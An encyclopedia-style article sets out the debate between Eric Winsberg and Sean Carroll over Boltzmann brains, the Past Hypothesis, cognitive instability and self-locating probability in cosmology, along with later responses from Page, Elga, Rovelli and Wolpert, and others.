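# Eric Winsberg's critique of Sean Carroll on Boltzmann brains and the Past Hypothesis

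## The low-entropy past, Boltzmann brains and the two positions

Eric Winsberg's critique of Sean Carroll is part of a debate in the philosophy of physics about whether we can learn anything about the origin of the universe from the direction of time. Carroll, a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology, argued in his book *From Eternity to Here* (2010) that the usual explanation of why ice melts and people age has two serious faults. He suggested that a cosmos that keeps producing new universes might fix both. Winsberg, a philosopher then at the University of South Florida, replied in *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)* (2012) that neither fault requires a new cosmology and that Carroll's model may not fix either one.

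The explanation at issue comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motions of large numbers of particles. Ludwig Boltzmann worked out its central ideas in the late nineteenth century, and Winsberg and Carroll both start from them.

### Entropy as volume

A microstate specifies the exact position and momentum of every particle in a system. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same in large-scale terms such as temperature and density. Each possible microstate can be represented as a point in an abstract space, and each macrostate as a region of that space. A macrostate's Boltzmann entropy is S = k log W, where W is the volume of its region and k is a constant that sets the units. Equilibrium is the macrostate with the largest volume and so the highest entropy.

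The volumes differ enormously. If a box holds 100 molecules and we record only how many are in the left half, one arrangement puts all of them on the left, while about 10^29 put fifty on each side. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and a real gas has something like 10^23. A system that starts in a small region will therefore almost certainly move into larger ones, which is the statistical form of the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy can still fall by chance, but the probability of a drop of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), with entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant.

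### Why the same reasoning fails for the past

Winsberg asks us to imagine a glass of water with half-melted ice cubes in it. If we know only this macrostate and make probability proportional to volume within it, we correctly predict that the ice will almost certainly have melted further in a few minutes.

The same calculation can be run backwards, because the fundamental laws are time-reversible, or very nearly so. For any sequence of motions they permit, they also permit the same sequence in reverse. Reversing every molecule's velocity produces the reverse sequence without changing the macrostate, since half-melted ice looks the same whichever way its molecules are moving. So if nearly all the microstates the glass could be in lead to more melted ice five minutes from now, nearly all of them also came from more melted ice five minutes ago. By this reasoning, the ice cubes formed by chance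 out of tepid water and have just begun to melt again.

This is consistent with the fact that almost every glass of whole ice cubes becomes a glass of half-melted ones, as the philosopher David Albert shows in *Time and Chance* (2000). By Liouville's theorem, a set of microstates keeps its volume as it evolves. The microstates of the present glass that evolved from whole cubes therefore fill no more volume than the "whole cubes" macrostate did, which is at most a fraction e^(−(S_now − S_then)) of the volume of the half-melted macrostate. So almost none of the microstates compatible with half-melted ice have whole cubes in their recent past.

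The same argument applies to everything, not just ice. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, points out that it would then follow that there was never an ice age, that the fossils in museums did not come from dinosaurs, and that the cosmic microwave radiation is not left over from the big bang. Photographs and history books can't be used to refute these conclusions because, as Albert points out, every such record is already part of the present macrostate from which the calculation starts, so the calculation also covers how the record formed. For example, it implies that a snapshot of a five-year-old boy most probably assembled itself, very slowly, from bits of paper and emulsion.

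### Boltzmann's two proposals

Boltzmann offered two possible solutions to the difficulty in an 1897 paper, part of an exchange with the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. One was to assume that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, "started from a very improbable state". He called this Assumption A and granted that nobody could prove it.

Boltzmann's alternative did not require a special beginning. He suggested that perhaps the universe as a whole is and always has been in equilibrium, with no overall direction of time. Here and there, a region the size of a galaxy temporarily fluctuates to lower entropy. Living things can exist only in such a region, and they will call the low-entropy direction "the past", much as people anywhere on Earth call the direction of its centre "down". Boltzmann had proposed the idea in *Nature* in 1895, where, according to Discover's *A Glimpse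 Into Boltzmann's Actual Brain*, he credited it to his old assistant, a Dr. Schuetz.

The fluctuation proposal makes few assumptions, but it leaves us with no evidence for any past at all. Half-melted ice in a glass could have formed in two ways. The water could have fluctuated out of equilibrium directly into half-melted ice, or it could have fluctuated further, into whole cubes that then partly melted. The second history needs a deeper dip in entropy, and deeper dips are exponentially rarer, so the ice is probably as far from equilibrium now as it has ever been.

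Winsberg extends the comparison to other cases. A picture of Napoleon is far more likely to be a fluctuation than a trace of French history, because a fluctuation that produces only the picture is much smaller than one that also produces Napoleon and France. A room with light at the window, surrounded by thermal chaos, is more likely than a room with a city outside. And if a person is only ever directly aware of his own mental state, the smallest fluctuation that accounts for it is a lone brain with apparent memories, surrounded by thermal equilibrium. Such an observer, whose memories record nothing that happened, is called a Boltzmann brain, to distinguish it from an ordinary observer, who arose by normal evolution from a low-entropy beginning.

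Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that a fluctuation from equilibrium is vastly more likely to produce a single brain than the conditions for brains to evolve. Evolution builds brains efficiently because the Earth is an open system far from equilibrium, and it is far from equilibrium only because the early universe had very low entropy. A fluctuation would have to produce that early state first, or at least a whole biosphere. This argument addresses a version of an earlier suggestion. Physics World's *Of arrows and eternity* (2010), a review of Carroll's book, raised the possibility that it might be easier for billions of galaxies to fluctuate into existence and life to emerge somewhere in them than for a sentient being to fluctuate into existence directly.

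### The standard account

Albert gives a reason why the special beginning has to be the beginning of the whole universe. If we assume that the glass held whole cubes five minutes ago and apply the probability rule to the macrostate at that time, we get the right history for the last five minutes. But the calculation also implies that the cubes were half-melted ten minutes ago. If we move the assumption back to ten minutes ago, the same error appears at earlier times. The regress stops only with an assumption about the entire universe at its start.

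Albert's finished theory consists of three laws, to which one adds whatever we know of the world's present condition:

- The dynamics, which for Albert's purposes are Newton's laws of motion and are time-reversible.
- The Past Hypothesis, according to which the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. Albert leaves it to cosmology to determine exactly which one.
- The statistical postulate, which makes probability proportional to volume within the region that the Past Hypothesis and our present information leave open.

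Winsberg states the last of these as a rule about the initial macrostate alone and calls it the low-entropy probabilistic postulate. In *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, Wallace (2023) treats the two formulations as equivalent and traces the name "Past Hypothesis" to Albert. The three laws together are the standard account.

The change from the failed calculation is smaller than it looks, because it concerns only which moment's entropy is taken as known. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, the H theorem*, model the entropy of the universe as a random process that is symmetric in time. If today's entropy is the one known value, the model implies that entropy rises toward both the past and the future, which makes the present the bottom of a fluctuation. The second law follows if the known value is instead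 a low entropy at the big bang. The mathematics does not determine which moment to use, so the choice is a separate assumption.

The choice, then, cannot rest on a direct reading of the records. Albert argues that we believe the Past Hypothesis as we believe a general law, because it helps us make good predictions. Suppose someone digs up a decayed boot embroidered with an "N". If we reason only from the present state, the chance of finding the matching boot nearby is minute. If we also assume the big bang, the boot becomes evidence that Napoleon existed and that more such boots may be in the ground. Experience supports the second expectation. The Past Hypothesis has wide support among physicists and philosophers, but Dogramaci argues that it has no principled justification if the laws are time-symmetric.

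### How the problem returns in the far future

A low-entropy beginning lets us trust our records only if we live reasonably soon after it. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a classical system with a finite volume of possible states will, after long enough, come back arbitrarily close to where it started. The proof follows any small region of the state space forward in equal time steps. By Liouville's theorem its successive images all have the same volume, so infinitely many of them cannot fit into a finite space without two overlapping. Tracing the overlap back in time shows that some states in the original region return to it. A refinement of the argument shows that all but a negligible set of them do.

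Zermelo had used the recurrence theorem to argue against Boltzmann that entropy cannot rise forever if everything recurs. The theorem raises a different problem for the standard account, in which the universe begins in a low-entropy state, passes through its one era of stars and galaxies, relaxes to equilibrium, and then fluctuates without end. Fluctuations into a brain that seems to remember a big bang are far more frequent than fluctuations into a new big bang. So a given set of memories and perceptions will occur perhaps once in an ordinary observer and endlessly often in Boltzmann brains. Winsberg calls this a Poincaré Boltzmann brain scenario, in which a theory with a low-entropy beginning still implies that we are probably later fluctuations.

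Modern cosmology gives the scenario a different physical basis. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a dark energy of constant density, and if it stays constant, matter thins out until space is almost empty. The result is called de Sitter space. Every observer in it is surrounded by a horizon, and no signal from beyond it can reach them. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that this horizon gives off faint thermal radiation, as the horizon of a black hole does, so de Sitter space never cools to absolute zero. It resembles a box of gas in equilibrium that can last forever, and fluctuations in it would produce low-entropy states, as Poincaré's recurrences do in the gas.

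Whether de Sitter space really fluctuates is an open question in physics, and Carroll has argued that it may not. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, contend that under plausible assumptions it settles into a quantum state that does not change with time. A particle detector placed in it would click, but the empty space contains no detector, and in an unchanging state nothing happens that could assemble a brain. Carroll later explained that this argument depends on a contested view of what counts as an event in a quantum state, and on the universe never running out of new states to enter. A universe with a limited number of states would keep fluctuating, and Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind had argued in 2002 for a picture in which the horizon limits the number of independent states to about e^(10^122).

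### Counting the brains

If fluctuations do occur, Carroll's 2017 estimate gives very lopsided numbers. He compares two hypothetical universes, each about the size of our observable universe. One lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of our universe. The other lasts about e^(10^122) seconds, the recurrence time of a system with the entropy of our future de Sitter space.

Ordinary observers arise in the aftermath of the big bang, so both universes contain the same number of them. Carroll puts that number between about 10^11, the number of people who have lived on Earth, and 10^124. The upper figure allows 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars, to leave room for civilisations that simulate conscious beings.

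To estimate how often Boltzmann brains appear, he needs to know how far entropy must fall to make one. A working brain should contain at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, with a total energy of nearly 10^33 electronvolts. The thermal radiation in de Sitter space carries only about 10^-33 electronvolts per particle, so making the brain uses up about 10^66 particles. The entropy of such radiation roughly equals its number of particles, so entropy falls by about 10^66, which gives a rate of about e^(−10^66) for brains.

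| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10^18 | e^(10^122) |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | effectively none | about e^(10^122) |

In the short-lived universe, multiplying that rate by the volume and the lifetime adds only about a hundred powers of ten, which is negligible for a number as small as e^(−10^66). In the long-lived one, the product is e^(10^122 − 10^66), and the subtraction changes the exponent by one part in 10^56. The crude inputs hardly matter for the same reason. A brain a billion times heavier would raise the dip to 10^75 without changing the result. The comparison depends on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts long enough for them to do so. A decay of the present vacuum, for instance, could end the era of fluctuations before any brains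 formed.

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, which a full description of the world can leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a case from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and then realised that he was that shopper. Similarly, a person could know the entire history of the long-lived universe, including its ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains, and still not know which of them he is. Getting from "most observers with my experiences are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably a Boltzmann brain" therefore requires a further rule, such as giving each of those observers an equal chance of being oneself.

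### Carroll's case and Winsberg's answer

Carroll accepts that the second law needs the Past Hypothesis, but he wants the hypothesis itself explained. In his *From Eternity to Book Club* post on chapter eight (2010), he argues that a randomly chosen state of the universe would have an unimaginably small chance of resembling the one we began with, and he takes this as a clue that our initial state was not chosen at random. The philosopher Craig Callender had replied that we should accept the low-entropy start as a brute fact. Carroll grants that it might be one, but thinks it would be crazy not to look for an explanation. Albrecht (2010), reviewing *From Eternity to Here*, notes that many cosmologists also want the features of the early universe to emerge naturally from the laws that govern it, but that its low entropy suggests they do not.

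The far future makes the complaint much stronger. We adopt the Past Hypothesis, an enormously improbable beginning that the standard account leaves unexplained, in order to trust our records. In a universe that fluctuates forever, it fails to justify that trust, since most observers with our records would still be Boltzmann brains. Nobody in the debate concludes that we are Boltzmann brains. Discover's *Boltzmann's Universe* describes the brains as a reductio ad absurdum of a certain kind of cosmology, and Carroll likewise concludes in his post on chapter ten (2010) that we do not live in an eternal universe of thermal fluctuations. On his view, a better cosmology would lead us to expect a beginning like ours and would make ordinary observers typical without a special assumption that they are. His own candidate, which he developed with Jennifer Chen in 2004, has low-entropy baby universes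 branching off from nearly empty space. In his post on the closing chapters (2010), he admits that nobody knows whether baby universes form in this way, but says he had heard of no other sensible dynamical origin for the arrow of time.

Winsberg argues that both worries rest on philosophical intuitions, which we should judge by where they lead. Carroll can call the low-entropy beginning improbable only by supposing that volume measures probability across the whole space of possible states, before any evidence comes in. A defender of the standard account can reply that its probabilities exist only within the initial macrostate, so the beginning itself has no probability, high or low. Carroll can insist that a theory get rid of Boltzmann brains on its own only by supposing that we may not simply add what Winsberg calls the Near Past Hypothesis, the postulate that we live before the universe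 first reaches equilibrium. Winsberg suspends judgment on both suppositions and follows Carroll's reasoning into the multiverse. A clear and compelling account of our origins would count in favour of the intuitions behind it, and an impasse would count against them, which is where he thinks they lead.

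## What is wrong with a theory that makes us probable Boltzmann brains

Carroll and Winsberg at first disagreed about what is wrong with a theory on which we are probably Boltzmann brains. In *From Eternity to Here*, Carroll treats the theory that the universe fluctuates forever as having failed an observational test. Winsberg argues that no observation could count against the theory.

### The claim of refutation

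*Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)* quotes Carroll making the claim on pages 312 to 314 of his book. He writes that if the universe settles into de Sitter space and keeps fluctuating, we should be the smallest departure from equilibrium consistent with our existence. Yet we find the rest of the universe far from equilibrium, and further experiments keep confirming it. He adds that in such a universe, overwhelmingly more observers will find themselves in cold, empty space than among stars and galaxies, so he calls our own surroundings a "direct disagreement between theory and observation".

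Carroll recounts the long history of this reasoning in his 2017 paper. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a fluctuating universe containing mathematical physicists should be as disordered at any date as their existence allows. Richard Feynman told first-year students that if our order were a fluctuation, we should expect disorder wherever we had not yet looked. Carroll repeated the argument in a 2013 blog post, *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*.

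Winsberg objects that a Boltzmann brain can have exactly our perceptions and memories, so nothing we perceive or remember is inconsistent with being one. More experiments don't help, because we only ever have records of them, and records can fluctuate into existence too. He thinks that once we accept the premises, our only reason to reject the conclusion that we are probably Boltzmann brains is a "desire to avoid insanity".

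Carroll later made the same point in a dialogue between two scientists. One says he can't be a fluctuation because his radio telescope picks up the cosmic microwave background. A chance patch of radiation would not last, so he waits a second, looks again and finds it still there. His colleague replies that in a randomly fluctuating universe, nearly everyone who remembers looking twice has fluctuated into existence with that memory.

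In *Zombies*, a blog post and the discussion under it, the physicist Jacques Distler (2013) tries to prove from our continued survival that we are not Boltzmann brains. Distler lets ε be the small chance that a Boltzmann brain lasts another microsecond, and δ the initial probability that one is an ordinary observer. After n microseconds, the probability of being a Boltzmann brain is ε^n(1 − δ) / (δ + ε^n(1 − δ)), which falls towards zero once ε^n is smaller than δ. Distler expects this to happen very quickly. But on Carroll's figures for the long-lived universe, δ is about e^(−10^122). Even if only one brain in 10^100 survived each microsecond, ε^n would take more than 10^119 microseconds to fall below δ, vastly longer than the present age of the universe. The calculation also assumes that the microseconds really passed, but a Boltzmann brain can form with a false memory of them.

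### Two predictions

Winsberg's note 21 suggests how Carroll came to see a refutation here. It separates two predictions that are easy to confuse:

- **Emptiness:** an observer should expect to find himself alone in empty space.
- **False records:** an observer who seems to see a universe with a big bang in its past is probably a fluctuation, and his records are false.

We can refute the emptiness prediction by looking around, but not the false-records prediction, which takes what we see as given and concerns what most probably produced it.

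The note quotes page 359 of Carroll's book, where Carroll says that most observers in such a universe will find themselves alone, and that far fewer will live inside a fluctuation resembling our big bang. Winsberg accepts this as a correct description of the population, but he denies that any available theory implies that *we* should have been among the majority.

That implication needs a rule about self-location, meaning which observers we should count ourselves among. Carroll's claim of refutation follows if we should reason as though we had been drawn at random from all observers, because a theory that fills the universe with lonely observers then predicts that we will see emptiness. The claim does not follow if we should compare ourselves only with observers who share our evidence.

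### Which observers to count

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an astronomer initially considers two possible universes equally likely. Universe A contains one observer, an ordinary one with the astronomer's evidence. Universe B contains the same observer, 1,000 fluctuated copies with the same evidence, and 1,000,000 fluctuated observers who see empty space.

| | Counting all observers | Counting only those with her evidence |
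|---|---|---|
| Probability of her evidence in A | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of her evidence in B | 1,001 / 1,001,001, or about 0.1% | 1 |
| Support for A over B | about 1,000 to 1 | none |
| Chance that she is ordinary, if B is true | 1/1,001 | 1/1,001 |

If she counts everyone, her evidence favours A by about 1,000 to 1. If she counts only observers who have her evidence, she learns nothing about which universe she is in, and she should still think that if she is in B, she is almost certainly a fluctuation. If she began by thinking A and B equally likely, she should then be nearly 50% confident that her records are false.

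The last row is the same in both columns because counting everyone makes B improbable but doesn't make her records any more trustworthy if B is true. The evidence against B comes entirely from the million observers who see emptiness. Without them, even counting everyone would give no reason to prefer A, but her records would be just as untrustworthy if B were true. This supports Winsberg's view that the sceptical problem and the supposed refutation are separate.

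The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki also argued against counting everyone, using an example about Jupiter. As Carroll reports it, we imagine learning that there was a 50% chance of life arising in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it did, it certainly produced an intelligent species with 10^12 members alive today. If these Jovians exist, they make up more than 99% of the intelligent observers in the solar system. Someone who counts all observers must then treat being human as strong evidence that Jovians don't exist, and should put the chance that they do below 1% without looking at Jupiter.

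Hartle and Srednicki conclude that a cosmological theory needs a separate assumption about which of its observers we might be. They call this assumption a xerographic distribution, and it need not give every observer an equal chance of being us. In the discussion under Distler's post, Srednicki argued that data can test only the combination of a cosmology and such a distribution. If the combination fails, we may reject the cosmology, as Carroll does, or keep it and reject the assumption of equal chances. Srednicki leaned towards keeping the cosmology but thought neither side had a compelling argument.

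Carroll accepts the lesson about Jupiter. In the 2017 paper he adopts Radford Neal's proposal to use all the data we have, including our apparent memories, and then treat ourselves as equally likely to be any observer who shares those data. Our data rule out our being Jovians, so we draw no conclusion about whether Jovians exist, but the same data don't rule out our being fluctuations. Hartle and Srednicki's framework would also let us concentrate the probability on ordinary observers, but Carroll calls this cheating because no observer can check whether he is ordinary.

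### Carroll's argument from cognitive instability

With the narrower count, Carroll can no longer say that observation refutes the theory, and in 2017 he describes that argument as "not quite correct". His new argument starts from the astronomer's position in universe B. Suppose we conclude from telescope observations and physics that the universe fluctuates forever. Then almost all observers with our data are fluctuations, so we probably are too. But if we are, the observations we remember, the laws we inferred from them and the calculation that predicted Boltzmann brains all formed in our heads by chance. So if we believe the theory, we lose our reasons for believing it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

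He admits that an unstable theory might be true, and that we could never gather evidence that would noticeably lower its probability. He proposes setting its prior probability, the credence we give it before considering any data, to zero or very close to it. He argues that it would be unreasonable to give much credence to the possibility that we have no right to give much credence to anything. He adds that we may reject such a theory "if only on pragmatic grounds". The rule applies to the whole cosmology, not just to the idea that we are fluctuations, so the astronomer in the example would discard universe B before looking at any data.

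This agrees with Winsberg, who wrote in 2012 that the standard account is "epistemologically unstable" because it implies that the experiments behind it probably never happened. Winsberg thinks we could keep the physics and add the Near Past Hypothesis, whereas Carroll thinks cosmologists must change the physics until the problem disappears. The 2017 paper does not cite Winsberg. Carroll replied to him directly in the 2012 blog post *The Arrow of Time in a Restless Universe*, where he discusses baby universes and counting observers but does not address the objection about refutation.

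Carroll had already made the instability argument before Winsberg's criticism. It appears on page 223 of his 2010 book, where he draws on David Albert. The 2017 paper credits that book, Albert's *Time and Chance* and a 2016 chapter by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. When Carroll discussed the relevant chapter of his book online in 2010, he also granted that we can never prove we are not Boltzmann brains, and said that no reliable chain of argument could convince us that we are. Winsberg's objection is therefore fair to pages 312 to 314 but not to the whole book, and his note mentions only page 359 as an exception. The origin of the term "cognitively unstable" is harder to trace. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, attributes it to Carroll and cites Albert for discussion of similar cases.

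### Whether ordinary probability is enough

The physicist Don Page agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks Carroll's rule is unnecessary. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), he argues that conventional Bayesian reasoning already rules the theories out. Page considers what share of the observations predicted by a theory resemble ours. Boltzmann brains form at random, so their experiences should vary far more than human ones, and most should be disordered. A theory in which they dominate therefore assigns our orderly experience a minute probability. A rival theory without them will end up much more probable, unless we initially thought it overwhelmingly improbable.

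This amounts to using the left-hand column of the table. Carroll's best answer is that conventional Bayesian reasoning doesn't require us to use that column, and that if we do, we must also accept the conclusion about Jupiter. Page's result depends on a choice about self-location that Bayes's theorem doesn't settle.

Carroll's alternative also has a serious problem. In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani considers a rule that leaves a theory's probability unchanged whenever the theory guarantees at least one observer with our evidence. A universe that fluctuates forever guarantees such an observer for any evidence. A short-lived universe usually gives only a small probability to anyone having exactly these experiences, so each added detail makes it less probable relative to the universe that fluctuates forever. Under this rule, a medieval peasant who looked at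 a cloud of a particular shape would gain massive support for a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Counting only observers who share our evidence can have the same effect. This helps explain why Carroll needs a prior of zero or extremely close to it, since ordinary observations might outweigh a prior that was merely low.

### Whether the instability is real

Elga denies that there is any instability. His argument starts with a case in which you swallow a pill from a bottle that you believe contains aspirin, then read on the label that it is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust what you read, and reading the label was your only reason to think you took it. If you didn't take it, you read the label correctly and have good reason to think you did, so neither belief seems stable.

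Elga fills in the probabilities in two ways and shows that, despite appearances, you reach a definite and stable opinion in both. Suppose first that you were certain beforehand that the bottle was accurately labelled and that nothing except Labelscramble could disturb your sight. You could then see those words only if you had taken the drug, so you should conclude that you took it. You can draw this conclusion without assuming that your eyes are reliable now, because it rests on the experience being more likely if you had taken the drug than if you had not. Now suppose instead that mislabelled bottles carry the names of real drugs, while Labelscramble makes you see random strings of 100 characters. Such strings would almost always be gibberish, so reading a meaningful label is nearly decisive evidence that you did not take the drug.

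He treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. If we reject equal chances for observers with the same evidence, we can believe that we are ordinary humans in a large universe. If we accept them, we should give that belief almost no credence. The main alternatives are then that we are ordinary humans in a small universe or Boltzmann brains in a large one. Our cosmological evidence would be surprising in the first case but far more surprising in the second, because the experiences of Boltzmann brains vary so much. So we should conclude that the universe is small. If the cosmological evidence were strong enough to overturn this comparison, we would have to weigh the Boltzmann brain hypothesis against other strange explanations, such as insanity or a vast conspiracy.

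Elga acknowledges that the calculation assumes an updating rule like Page's and that nobody knows which rule is correct. Carroll can also reply that the Labelscramble pill impairs only a person's ability to read labels. Someone who took it can still rely on her memory of how bottles are labelled and on her ability to work out probabilities. A Boltzmann brain has no faculty it can still rely on, and Carroll's argument explicitly extends this doubt to the reasoning we used to work out what the theory predicts.

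Even if Elga is right, much of Carroll's objection still holds. Anyone who accepts equal chances still cannot be confident both that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and that ordinary astronomy revealed this. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, argues that this is the serious worry. Our only reason to think we are Boltzmann brains would be what human scientists seem to have told us, and a Boltzmann brain knows nothing about human scientists, so we can't be rationally required to think we probably are one. But when scientific evidence appears to support a theory that undermines that evidence, we have reason to suspect that we have been misled about the evidence, even if we reject the idea that we are Boltzmann brains.

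### From instability to a prior of zero

Even real instability might not justify Carroll's remedy. Maggiani gives an example from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in which a group manipulates all of someone's evidence, including the evidence about the manipulation. The victim could never have good evidence for the theory that this is happening, but if the theory were plausible in itself and explained what he saw, it might deserve more than negligible credence.

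Maggiani takes another objection from an earlier draft of Elga's paper. Suppose we build a machine that creates vast numbers of deceived minds if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Most observers in a world where the war happens would then be deceived, so a general version of Carroll's rule gives that world almost no probability. We would have to conclude either that the machine prevents nuclear war or that something will always stop us from building it. Carroll could reply that he meant the rule for cosmological theories, not for events that depend on human choices. But he would then need to explain why implying that most observers are deceived counts against a theory in one case and not in the other.

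Maggiani's own proposal is to treat the standard cosmological model as an effective theory, one we trust only within a certain range. Physicists likewise trust quantum field theory at the scales where they have tested it but expect a deeper theory to replace it at much shorter distances. A single Boltzmann brain would take around 10^(10^66) years to appear, and nothing we have observed shows that the model still holds after that long. It could break down before then and require a deeper theory, perhaps one in which the vacuum decays.

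Carroll could accept most of this, since he also wants cosmologists to modify the model or find a better one, but in practice Maggiani sees no need to reject the model in the meantime. We cannot infer from the model's limited range, however, that the deeper theory is free of Boltzmann brains. Maggiani concedes that even if each theory that predicts them is improbable, the whole group might not be. To be confident that we are not Boltzmann brains, we still need an anti-sceptical assumption that gives the group a low prior. This is a milder form of Carroll's rule, and Maggiani leaves its justification to the traditional philosophical debate about scepticism.

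### Reasoning in a circle

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find the fault in the reasoning that leads to Boltzmann brains. That reasoning combines the laws of physics with our present data. But laws relate what happens at different times, so we can infer them only if our records of earlier times are reliable. If we assume the records are reliable, we are not Boltzmann brains, and without that assumption we have no grounds for the laws the argument needs. Rovelli and Wolpert compare this reasoning to convicting a man on one security tape while hiding a second tape that clears him.

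Carroll can say that this circle is what he means by cognitive instability. We trust our records, infer a cosmology from them, and find that it implies we should not trust them. If we also assume that we are equally likely to be any observer with our evidence, we cannot both accept the cosmology and trust the records. Carroll, Rovelli and Wolpert all trust the records, but Carroll rejects the cosmology, while Rovelli and Wolpert refuse to draw the sceptical conclusion. The contradiction alone does not show which response is right.

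Avoiding the contradiction is not enough either, as Rovelli and Wolpert show with a variant in which the universe fluctuated to its lowest entropy 500 years ago. Entropy would have risen ever since, so our memories and nearly all the experiments of modern physics would be genuine, but the apparent remains of ancient Rome would not. This hypothesis does not undermine itself, and Rovelli and Wolpert argue that no present data could confirm or refute it. If we move the date back to the big bang, we get the Past Hypothesis, which they prefer because it fits much cosmological data. A theory of endless fluctuations would make even the 500-year version far less likely than a fluctuation happening now, because the earlier fluctuation needs a deeper fall in entropy. Anyone who wants to keep such a theory and trust the records must add an assumption about when we live.

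## Whether we may assume that we live early in cosmic history

Winsberg proposes adding that assumption to the standard account as another explicit postulate, which he calls the Near Past Hypothesis in *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)*. The hypothesis is that our present state lies between the universe's initial state and the time when the universe first relaxes to equilibrium or, in the modern version of the problem, first reaches de Sitter space. Boltzmann brains take so long to appear that this interval should contain practically none. Anyone living in it can therefore expect most of their records to be genuine, and cosmologists don't need to change the physics.

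### The transcendental defence

No observation can confirm the Near Past Hypothesis, because a fluctuation with our memories would seem to make the same observations we do. Winsberg defends the hypothesis by what he calls transcendental reasoning, in which he starts from something we have and works out what must be true for us to have it. We have experimental evidence for physics, which we can have only if our records of experiments are mostly genuine. Given the rest of the standard account, those records are probably genuine only if we live before the first equilibrium.

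Winsberg points out that the Past Hypothesis has the same status. We can't observe the universe's first state directly either, and without a low-entropy beginning, the rest of the standard account would imply that our records are probably fluctuations. If we accept the Past Hypothesis because we could have no evidence without it, we seem to have the same reason to accept the Near Past Hypothesis. This is a strong reply to Carroll, who accepts the Past Hypothesis even though he wants an explanation for it.

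The defence will not persuade anyone who doubts that we have evidence. Wolpert and colleagues warn that arguments about Boltzmann brains, the Past Hypothesis, the second law and the reliability of data often depend on one another in unstated ways, which easily leads to circular reasoning. For example, we may trust our data because entropy was low in the past, and believe that entropy was low because of our data. They conclude that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the second law are in one respect "equally legitimate (or not)", since each depends on an arbitrary choice of one moment at which to fix the universe's entropy. Winsberg avoids a hidden circle by taking as a premise that we have evidence. His postulate also includes a claim about how soon after the big bang we live, which a low entropy at the big bang leaves open.

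### A claim about which observer we are

The Past Hypothesis describes the universe, and it is true or false for everyone in it. The Near Past Hypothesis adds nothing to the universe's history. It is a self-locating belief, so even a complete history of the universe would leave it open. The philosopher Eddy Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, compares such claims to the "you are here" arrow on a map. (He is not the Jennifer Chen who worked with Carroll.)

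Hartle and Srednicki's xerographic distribution places this arrow by assigning each observer in a cosmological model a probability that we are that observer. The table shows three such distributions for universe B from the preceding section, which contains one ordinary astronomer, 1,000 fluctuated copies with her evidence and 1,000,000 fluctuated observers who see empty space.

| Rule | Probability of being the ordinary astronomer | Probability of being one of her copies | Probability of being one who sees empty space |
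|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all observers | 1/1,001,001 | about 0.1% | about 99.9% |
| Equal chances for those with her evidence | 1/1,001 | 1,000/1,001 | 0 |
| Near Past Hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Near Past Hypothesis raises her probability of being ordinary from 1/1,001 to 1. It does not help her decide between universes A and B, because her evidence is now certain in both. If she began by thinking them equally likely, she still does, but she can trust her records in either case, so believing in universe B no longer undermines her reasons for believing in it.

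### Carroll's objection

Carroll's objection that it is cheating to count only ordinary observers applies here, since nobody can check whether they live before the first equilibrium. A distribution confined to ordinary observers also rules out in advance some observers that the cosmology predicts. In a universe that fluctuates forever, some observers live after a fluctuation large enough to make a galaxy, and they work out more or less correct laws of physics. Others have misleading data for a while, then correct their theories when the cosmic microwave background disappears from their telescopes. Carroll asks why we should be certain from the start that we are not among them. He adds that many people around us have badly mistaken memories or ideas about physics, and that it would be odd to exclude them from the observers we might be. For these reasons, he rejects the cosmology itself.

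The point about mistaken people does not affect Winsberg's version, which sorts observers by when they live, so a confused person alive today still counts. The point about facts we can't check is more serious, although it seems at first to apply equally to the Past Hypothesis. Carroll could answer that the two assumptions differ in who gets misled. In universe B, the astronomer and her 1,000 copies can all adopt the Near Past Hypothesis for the same reasons, and all but one of them will be wrong. Winsberg could reply that assigning equal chances would mislead the astronomer, who would give up good evidence because her copies have none. Which policy is better depends on whether reason requires her to treat herself as one of the 1,001.

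### Whether reason requires equal chances

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that it does not. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's position. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know what time it is, but a biological process determined when she woke, and her guesses should reflect what she knows about that process. Now suppose a man who believes he is Dr Evil learns that Dr Evil has a duplicate with exactly the same experiences. No process placed him in one body or the other. Both bodies exist, and no further physical fact could settle which one is his.

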